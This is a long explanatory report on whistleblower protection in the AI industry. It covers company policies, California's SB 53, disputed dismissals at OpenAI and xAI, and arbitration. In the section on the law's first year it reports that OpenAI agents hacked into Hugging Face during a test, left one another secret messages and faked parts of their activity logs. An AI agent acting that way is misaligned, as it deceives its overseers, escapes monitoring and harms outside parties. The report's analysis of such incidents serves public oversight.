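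After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a book critical of the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting it, according to Transformer. She didn't work on AI models, but the case suggests Meta is willing to use its contracts against critics. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts between Google's management and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

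The table compares the companies' positions with the letter's four principles. AIWI said in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies, and it has not rated Microsoft.

| Company | Freedom to criticise | Anonymous channel | Raising concerns outside the company | Making confidential information public | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 policy | Not in the policy, but OpenAI had changed its standard exit papers | Yes, to the company | Government agencies | No protection | Managers, personnel, legal team, hotline |
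| OpenAI, 2026 policy | As in 2024 | Yes, to the company, and may reach a board committee | Government agencies and Congress | Only in the European appendix | Compliance team for safety concerns |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Promise not to enforce non-disparagement terms over safety | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | NDAs don't block safety whistleblowing | Unclear | Responsible Scaling Officer or president |
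| Google DeepMind | Partial (7 out of 10 for Google) | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished |
| Meta | No public commitment (0 out of 10) | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished |
| xAI | No public commitment (0 out of 10) | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished | Policy unpublished |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

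No company in the table is known to have fully adopted the principle on confidential information. None of the companies that AIWI rated has published regular figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them.

### AIWI's campaign and survey

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations signed up. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency. At Level 0 a company discloses little more than that it has a policy, and at Level 1 it publishes the policy. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. Of the six companies AIWI rated, including the French developer Mistral, only OpenAI and later Anthropic published a policy, and none reached Level 2.

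The ratings measure openness, so a company could score well with a bad policy. Publication is still useful because it lets outsiders find problems like the ones in OpenAI's categories. Outsiders would learn more from Level 2, which isn't an unusual request. AIWI cites a study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54 per cent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Not every company welcomed the campaign. Karl Koch, AIWI's co-founder, told Transformer that one AI company, which he didn't name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

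AIWI also warns employees that internal channels can be risky, reporting that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. However, about three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had also raised the problem internally first. If that share is typical, internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if they ran no extra risk. They probably do run some extra risk, because a company can't retaliate against a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

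There is less evidence about what AI employees think of these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and says a large share didn't know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system, but its campaign page doesn't give the number of interviewees. One respondent to an anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these answers show what some insiders fear but not how common those fears are.

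A larger survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University could help. It is for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and it includes questions about what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report, but no results or sample size appear to be public yet. AIWI has to protect respondents' identities while checking that they work at these companies, which is difficult. It promises "no metadata collection" near the top of the survey page but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, so a cautious employee might decide not to finish it.

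### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 a dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it can be to separate raising concerns from revealing secrets. By 1 October the company had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear breaches of its rules on handling information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

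The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department hadn't removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

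Koch and two co-authors concluded that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. Their conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because the public knows OpenAI's reasons for each dismissal only from the people it dismissed. OpenAI hasn't published evidence for its own account, though it may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private.

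Stronger whistleblower policies might not have helped. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns, but Korbak says he was doing work the company had assigned to him. The 2024 letter would have let employees talk to an independent organisation such as METR as long as they protected trade secrets, and an investigation of a security incident involves many secrets. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies for the investigation as it went along, and made the more basic request that it set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, employees are safest telling evaluators as little as possible.

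## California's SB 53

An employee who relies on OpenAI's or Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may have little legal recourse if the company breaks it. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has forbidden developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees in California who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

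Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed Wiener's tougher SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom then commissioned the study by Bommasani and colleagues, which Wiener drew on for SB 53.

SB 53 requires developers to publish and report information about safety, and an employee can report a company for breaking any of these duties. The law also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, which protect whistleblowers.

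### Which companies the law covers

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The whistleblower protections apply at both kinds of company, but only the large ones have to set up an anonymous internal channel.

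The law creates no register of covered companies, and developers rarely publish how much computing power they have used. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large.

That list is now out of date. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the $500 million, so xAI almost certainly counts as a large developer. Anthropic was not on the list but had expected the law to cover it. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted, the company wrote that SB 53 would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

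Google, Meta and Microsoft easily exceed the revenue threshold, so whether the law covers them depends only on how much computing power their models use. The committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much as models did in 2023. If the projection was about right, the law very probably covers Google by now and may well cover Meta and Microsoft.

The definitions may also change. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) identifies which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

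LawAI points out that the Labor Code applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law, so it would not protect a Google DeepMind researcher in London on a British contract.

### What every employee can report

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law. The protection covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Employees who make an honest and reasonable mistake are still protected. But section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors or reports of dangers that are legal, and until recently few laws dealt with AI safety.

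SB 53 made more conduct illegal. A large frontier developer must now:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- summarise its risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators took part, whenever it releases a new model
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury
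- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework.

A large developer that breaches its own published framework now breaks California law. This may not have been true when Bommasani and colleagues wrote their study. Any employee of the developer, including an accountant, can report the breach and claim protection under section 1102.5, and the Attorney General can sue the company for up to $1 million per violation.

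How much this helps depends on what companies promise, since each developer writes its own framework and can keep it vague. A false statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Developers with lower revenue have some of the same duties but face no penalty under SB 53 for breaking them. Companies can redact published documents, but only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, security or public safety. An employee who saw managers redact an embarrassing result for any other reason could report that too.

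### Covered employees and catastrophic risk

Section 1107.1 gives further rights to a smaller group, "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a lawful activity if they have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

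It is still unclear exactly who belongs to this group, and the courts may have to decide. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes injury or property damage, so LawAI argues that the group could include anyone who works on information security. A narrower reading might include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

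- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, so a stock market crash alone would not qualify as a catastrophe.

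These conditions leave out some very serious harms. If a criminal gang directed a model to attack hospitals, the attack might not count, however much damage it did, because it would have human oversight. LawAI notes that hundreds of deaths caused by a model in separate incidents would not count either.

The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news organisation, reported that SB 53 protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe or report a violation of the law. This makes the law look weaker than it is. Most critical safety incidents, as the law defines them, involve actual harm, but that definition only determines which employees are covered. Under section 1107.1, those employees can report a danger even if no one has been hurt. An employee without a lawyer could easily make the same mistake and stay silent.

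### Who may receive a report

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It isn't clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the US Attorney General, but this matters less because the latter would presumably count as a federal authority anyway.

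Covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The older law behind the hotline provides some confidentiality, although LawAI criticises the lack of any confidentiality requirement for employees' reports to the state. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Neither rule clearly guarantees confidentiality through a full investigation.

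Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and response. This requirement is stricter than OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for telling people the outcome of a safety concern. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This could help if middle managers are keeping bad news from the board.

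An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. LawAI points out that someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. The law doesn't stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which would be easier if only a small safety team had access to the channel.

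Developers must tell covered employees about these rights by displaying a notice at work or sending a written one each year. That could help the many insiders who, according to AIWI, don't understand their company's system.

### What an employee can win

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

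The employee can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge has to consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from using their rights, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. This could matter a lot to someone with unvested equity, because their shares would presumably continue to vest if the order kept them in their job.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000, according to LawAI, and a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes. The maximum penalty for failing to publish a required document is $1 million, 100 times as high.

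Companies therefore have more to fear from an employee's lawsuit, but it isn't clear how much a court could award. Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't list back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, while LawAI expects damages to be available under existing law. Luskin adds that Californians can already sue over dismissals that violate public policy. SB 53 doesn't cancel agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, so some cases may never reach open court.

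### Three people who learn of the same danger

Suppose a large developer's unreleased model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen that could kill hundreds of people. Managers plan to release it in two weeks with a filter meant to block such requests. A safety evaluator, a product engineer and a freelance tester all have good reason to think the filter doesn't work.

| | Safety evaluator | Product engineer | Contracted tester |
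|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they may tell with protection if the company has followed its framework | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, covered colleague who can investigate | Nobody, unless there is some other violation of law | Nobody |
| Whom they may tell with protection if the company has skipped a test that its framework requires | The same people, plus any other government agency | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Nobody |
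| Belief needed | Reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger, or a violation | Reasonable cause to believe there is a violation | Not applicable |
| Protection | Ban on retaliation, right to sue, legal fees, temporary court orders | Similar remedies, for reporting the violation only | None under SB 53 or section 1102.5 |
| Going to the press | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | No protection |

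The table assumes that the engineer isn't a covered employee, but a court might disagree if his work included the filter. If the company hasn't broken any rule, his safest course may be to tell the evaluator, who can report the danger with protection. He might gain protection himself when the model comes out, if the company's published report misleadingly said that the filter worked. That would be a violation he could report, though the public would already have the model.

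The tester can still call the Attorney General's hotline, but the company could end his contract in response. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that he is really an employee.

If the evaluator told a newspaper, the company could fire her and perhaps sue her for breach of confidentiality. If she had already reported to the Attorney General, that report would remain protected, but the company could say that it fired her for the interview. Outside safety organisations aren't on the list of recipients either, so SB 53 would have been little help to the OpenAI researchers who said they lost their jobs over contact with such groups, unless they had also made a protected report.

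### How contractors lost their protection

SB 53 included whistleblower protection from the start. In April 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the bill contained little except protection for people who reported "critical risks" and a plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties later. Before the September changes, the bill protected "employees and contractors", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

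An Assembly committee passed a weakened version of the bill on 29 August. Between 2 and 5 September, legislators removed protection for contractors and limited what remained mainly to staff whose jobs cover critical safety incidents. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, removing contractors was one of the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. It would leave auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, without protection, according to the same analysis. In that round of changes, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

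It is still unclear who asked for contractors to be dropped from the bill. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the talks. Wiener said he couldn't remember many of the details, and the Senate Rules Committee released no direct correspondence with him or his staff.

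Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the clearest explanation, saying AI companies had worried that insiders would reveal trade secrets and that protecting more people would lead to more abuse of the protections. The worry about trade secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, as SB 53 does. It is a weaker reason to leave out contractors, because a contractor who told only the Attorney General wouldn't be giving secrets to a competitor.

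Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. They can also be easier to punish, since a company can decline to renew their contracts.

### The arguments over the law

Critics think the law protects too few people and covers too few dangers. LawAI notes that an employee who expects 49 deaths would have no protection unless the company had also broken a law, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Federal laws in some industries protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" with no minimum number of deaths. Wiener called SB 53 bold for covering dangers that break no law, but the San Francisco Public Press found that federal aviation, car and railway laws already did so and protected contractors too.

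Luskin argues that whistleblowers would have to show more than a good-faith belief, and that the thresholds will lead to expensive litigation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball". Both overstate the problem a little, because an employee only has to show that it was reasonable to believe in the danger, not that a disaster will happen. But SB 53 doesn't say how probable a disaster must be for the danger to be "substantial", so a cautious researcher who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that kills thousands might stay silent rather than be the first to test whether the law protects them.

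Business groups also complained that the law was vague, but they wanted it scaled back. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called its terms "inherently subjective" and noted that researchers can disagree about what counts as a risk. They thought existing whistleblower laws were enough and that one industry shouldn't have its own rules. But the laws they cited would not have helped much with AI risks. One covers unsafe workplaces, while an AI model may mostly endanger people outside the workplace. Another, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, mainly covers fraud. Anthropic supported the bill and described its whistleblower protections as clear.

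The best argument for limiting the strongest protection to safety staff is that they are the most likely to understand the danger, so their reports should be better informed. This fits with how unevenly knowledge spreads inside AI companies. The drawback is that the developer decides who does safety work. If it put one small team in charge of all such risks, an engineer elsewhere who came across a problem would have much weaker protection.

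LawAI's other main criticism is that nobody has a duty to act on a warning. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks either. The lack of a duty to act could matter more than the $10,000 fine because, as Beri and Baker found, many whistleblowers doubt anyone will act on a report.

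### The law's first year

SB 53 had its first big test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during an internal test. According to the local news site Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

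Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, usually death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer designed the test to provoke such behaviour. The faked logs look relevant to the fourth kind, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than trying to provoke deception, but someone would also have to show that they materially increased catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the episode showed the need for better information-sharing rules.

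Despite the official's answer, an employee who reported the hack might still have been protected, because the test for employees concerns what the company's activities might cause in the future. A covered employee could have argued that agents able to escape and attack another company might do far worse next time. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and the public learned of its role in July, so an early report could have made a difference.

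Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack in August. At the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 15 November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The accusations include deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

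SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so those accusations resemble a breach of it. But states can also sue over deceptive claims under older consumer law, so the resemblance alone doesn't make this a case under SB 53. The public nuisance claim may matter more to whistleblowers. If the courts accept it, the Attorney General could act against a dangerous practice that breaks none of SB 53's rules, which would partly answer LawAI's criticism.

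There is no public count yet of whistleblower reports under the law. The Attorney General must publish a summary each year from 1 January 2027, but it will contain only anonymous, combined information about reports his office has reviewed. A low number could mean that companies were behaving well or that employees were afraid to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

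OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend options by 16 November, including wider incident reporting and auditors based inside companies (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Wider reporting duties would help whistleblowers even if the Labor Code stayed the same, because any employee could then report a company that hid a similar incident.

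## The xAI lawsuit and the difficulty of proving retaliation

An employee who sues over a dismissal has to convince a court that safety complaints were part of the reason for it. On 9 June 2026, Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the chatbot Grok, sued its developer, xAI, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX. He alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns.

### What Kim alleges

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of the first members of its post-training team, which adjusts how a model behaves after initial training. He later led work on research tools for Grok, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by a law firm that represents employees. He says he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that Grok lacked safeguards to keep it from discriminating, spreading misinformation or helping people make weapons.

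Kim's main dispute was with his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's claim that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the measures Kim wanted. AIChief's *xAI sued for firing engineer over Grok safety warnings* reports that Kim also alleges that Ba "would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one" and that Musk eventually had to intervene.

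Kim planned to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He says that shortly before then, Ba called him to a meeting and told him they should go their separate ways, without giving a satisfactory explanation. Kim says he also lost equity. He wants compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke the law.

In October 2026 Kim testified to the New York City Council that his boss had told him work on AI safety was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). He also said that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. According to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, he told the council that only three of about 200 technical employees had worked on safety training. Former colleagues could confirm or deny that number, but confirming it wouldn't show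 why xAI fired him.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the suit in June. At the October hearing, which SpaceX attended only after a subpoena, its senior manager for government affairs, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. The answer is surprising, since the press had covered the suit four months earlier. But companies often keep staff away from the details of a pending case, and Menin was hardly neutral, having just introduced a bill to give AI whistleblowers a share of fines.

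As of early December, no court ruling or formal reply from the companies was public, so nearly everything known about the dismissal comes from Kim.

### Which law applies

xAI fired Kim more than three months before SB 53 took effect. New laws in California normally apply only to later conduct unless legislators say otherwise, so he has to rely on older law. He is suing for retaliation, presumably under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and for wrongful discharge.

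Section 1102.5 doesn't cover lawful dangers to the public, so Kim's claim requires reasonable cause to believe that xAI was breaking a law. The duties that SB 53 placed on developers were not yet in force in 2025, so fewer laws applied to xAI.

SB 53 might not have helped Kim even if it had been in force. It gives its strongest protection to employees responsible for managing the most serious risks. Kim's job was to build research tools, so xAI could have argued that he didn't qualify for it.

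### How a court would decide

Kim would first have to show that he made a protected report. Complaints to a supervisor count, and Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes repeated complaints of that kind. It wouldn't matter if Ba already knew about the problems, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that employees can claim protection for telling an employer something it already knows. The law also protects people whose employer fears they may report a violation, which could help Kim if xAI fired him to prevent the presentation.

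The content of those complaints may be a bigger problem for Kim. He alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from promoting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. This ties his safety concerns to the law, but it is a prediction. xAI could argue that he never reported an actual violation. It is also unclear when a company breaks the law if its chatbot helps someone build a bomb. Kim's belief only has to have been reasonable, so much depends on what he wrote at the time. An email that named a law would help him much more than one that only called Grok dangerous.

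He would then have to show that xAI harmed him, which is easy for someone who lost his job. Showing harm is harder for an employee whose manager gives her duller projects or a smaller bonus.

Next, Kim would have to show that his report more likely than not contributed to his dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. Timing is the usual evidence. Since 2024, a related section of the Labor Code has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, although the employer can rebut this. But timing is weak evidence when a person complains often, because someone who complains every month will have complained recently whenever the company fires them.

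The planned presentation is better evidence because it was a single event. Kim would have a strong case if xAI's records showed that Ba decided on the firing right after hearing about the presentation, but the timing could be a coincidence if they showed that managers had agreed on the dismissal in July. Musk's alleged support for safety testing could help either side. The company could argue that it had no reason to punish someone for wanting what Musk wanted, while Kim could argue that Ba had a reason because the presentation would have exposed Ba's conduct to Musk.

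If Kim proves all this, xAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to his reports. This standard is much higher than "more likely than not". Poor reviews from before his first complaint would help xAI, while a reason it first gave after he sued would look suspicious. Kim's claim that Ba gave no good explanation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies don't owe at-will staff a reason and their lawyers often advise them to say little.

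Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Kim's complaints played a part in his firing and a 60 per cent chance that xAI would have fired him regardless. Kim should win, because 60 per cent meets his burden of proof but not xAI's, which is higher. If the jury instead put the chance that xAI would have fired him regardless at, say, 90 per cent, xAI would win even though the complaints had probably contributed.

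California's Supreme Court confirmed this approach in 2022, in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman. He had reported his manager for allegedly telling him to mix unpopular paint in the wrong colour, which would have forced the shop to sell it at a deep discount and saved the manufacturer from buying back unsold stock. His employer said it had fired him for poor sales. A lower court had made Lawson prove that this reason was false, but the Supreme Court ruled that he didn't have to. Kim's wrongful discharge claim is harder to prove, because the complaints must have been a substantial reason for the dismissal.

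### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety team, for allegedly leaking information. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had sent it to board members after a serious security incident. He said the personnel department then gave him a formal warning, and that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

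According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he had unusually direct evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. He might still have lost in court, because weak security isn't necessarily illegal, and reporting a lawful weakness wouldn't have been protected. He doesn't appear to have sued.

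The other case concerns Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led OpenAI's product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired her in January, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had told colleagues that OpenAI wasn't good enough at blocking child-exploitation material or keeping adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false".

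Her concerns were closer to existing law than Aschenbrenner's, since child-exploitation material is illegal. SB 53 was in force by then but would have done little for her, because this kind of harm isn't a catastrophic risk under that law. A court would probably focus on whether OpenAI would have fired her anyway, looking at when the complaint about her arrived, who investigated it and what happened to other managers accused of similar conduct.

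### Why outsiders can rarely tell

In all three cases, the most useful evidence is in the company's files. A former employee can usually get the relevant emails and personnel records only by suing, and the public sees them only if they become part of the court record. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody could prove Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation.

An innocent company may also have good reasons to say little. If OpenAI published its evidence against Beiermeister, it could expose the male employee who complained of discrimination. He deserves protection too, and a company would be treating him badly if it ignored his complaint because the accused manager was a safety critic. Dismissed employees have their own reasons to tell the story in a particular way, such as money, reputation or sincere anger. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, shortly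 before he sued. Taking that job shows that he takes AI safety seriously, but the suit also draws attention to the organisation he runs.

Both explanations can be true. A manager tired of an employee's warnings may look harder for misconduct and find some. In that case the employee did break a rule, but would have kept the job by staying quiet. California's test can deal with such cases because it depends on what the company would have done without the report, but an outsider can't determine that from two press statements.

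### What colleagues learn

Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone still at the company draws a lesson from how hard retaliation is to prove. Employees can become more cautious without proof. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the company fired her colleague for his warnings. That could easily be enough to stop her from giving a warning herself, particularly if she has millions of dollars in unvested equity. An unexplained dismissal can scare her as much as a retaliatory one, even if the company did nothing wrong.

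Colleagues sometimes know more than the public about a dismissal. They may have seen the dismissed person mishandle documents or treat people badly, and so feel reassured that the dismissal was fair. No one has measured how often this happens at AI companies. An independent review that staff trusted could help an honest employer show that it acted fairly without publishing the personnel file.

An employee who understands the legal test can prepare for it by reporting concerns in writing, with dates and the name of the law the company may be breaking. But managers may see this as preparation for a lawsuit. Taking copies home as evidence could also break confidentiality rules and give the company a reason to dismiss the employee.

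### Arbitration and settlements

Many disputes never reach a public court because the employee has signed an arbitration agreement, which sends claims to a private decision-maker whom both sides accept. Arbitration has no jury, usually no public file, and very limited rights of appeal. California passed a law barring employers from requiring these agreements, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that federal law overrode it.

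A case against SpaceX shows how much an arbitration agreement can matter. Santiago (2026) reports in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration* that SpaceX fired eight engineers who had circulated a letter calling Musk's social media posts sexual harassment. It told the four it had identified as writing the letter that the letter was the reason. The engineers sued in 2024, and SpaceX denies their allegations. All eight had signed arbitration agreements. On 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that they could stay in court, but only because a federal law exempts disputes over sexual harassment from forced arbitration. The exemption also covers retaliation for opposing harassment.

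It isn't public whether Kim signed an arbitration agreement with xAI. If he did, the company could ask the court to send his case to arbitration, and he probably couldn't use the exemption because his reported claims don't involve sexual harassment. Disputes over arbitration can also be slow. The ruling in the engineers' case came more than two years after they sued, and it only settled that their claims could continue in court (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*).

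The National Women's Law Center's *Shumway v. SpaceX, et al* (2026) calls forced arbitration "closed-door and secretive". The centre filed a brief in the engineers' case, so it isn't neutral, but the description is mostly fair. California makes arbitration companies publish basic data, including the employer's name and who won, but the public learns little from this about what happened. Arbitration can be faster and cheaper than a trial, and some employees prefer privacy because they don't want future employers to read about the dispute.

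A win in arbitration may not help the next employee either. The National Law Review describes a 2026 case in which a lower court used a few arbitrators' decisions to cancel the arbitration agreements of hundreds of other people. The Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling because federal law doesn't let courts cancel agreements on the basis of separate proceedings between different parties.

Cases that reach court often end in a settlement. Suppose an employee has a 30 per cent chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost the company $2 million and the employee $1 million. The company expects to lose $5 million by going to trial and the employee expects to gain $2 million, so any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off. The public would learn more from a trial but has no say in the negotiations.

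Settlements usually include a promise of confidentiality. California doesn't let companies use these promises to hide the facts of a lawsuit over workplace harassment or discrimination, but this rule doesn't clearly cover a suit over AI safety. If Kim settled, his complaint would probably stay public without any finding on whether it was true. xAI would have more reason to offer him a generous settlement if its own emails supported his account, because a trial could make them public.

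## Whistleblower protection under the EU AI Act

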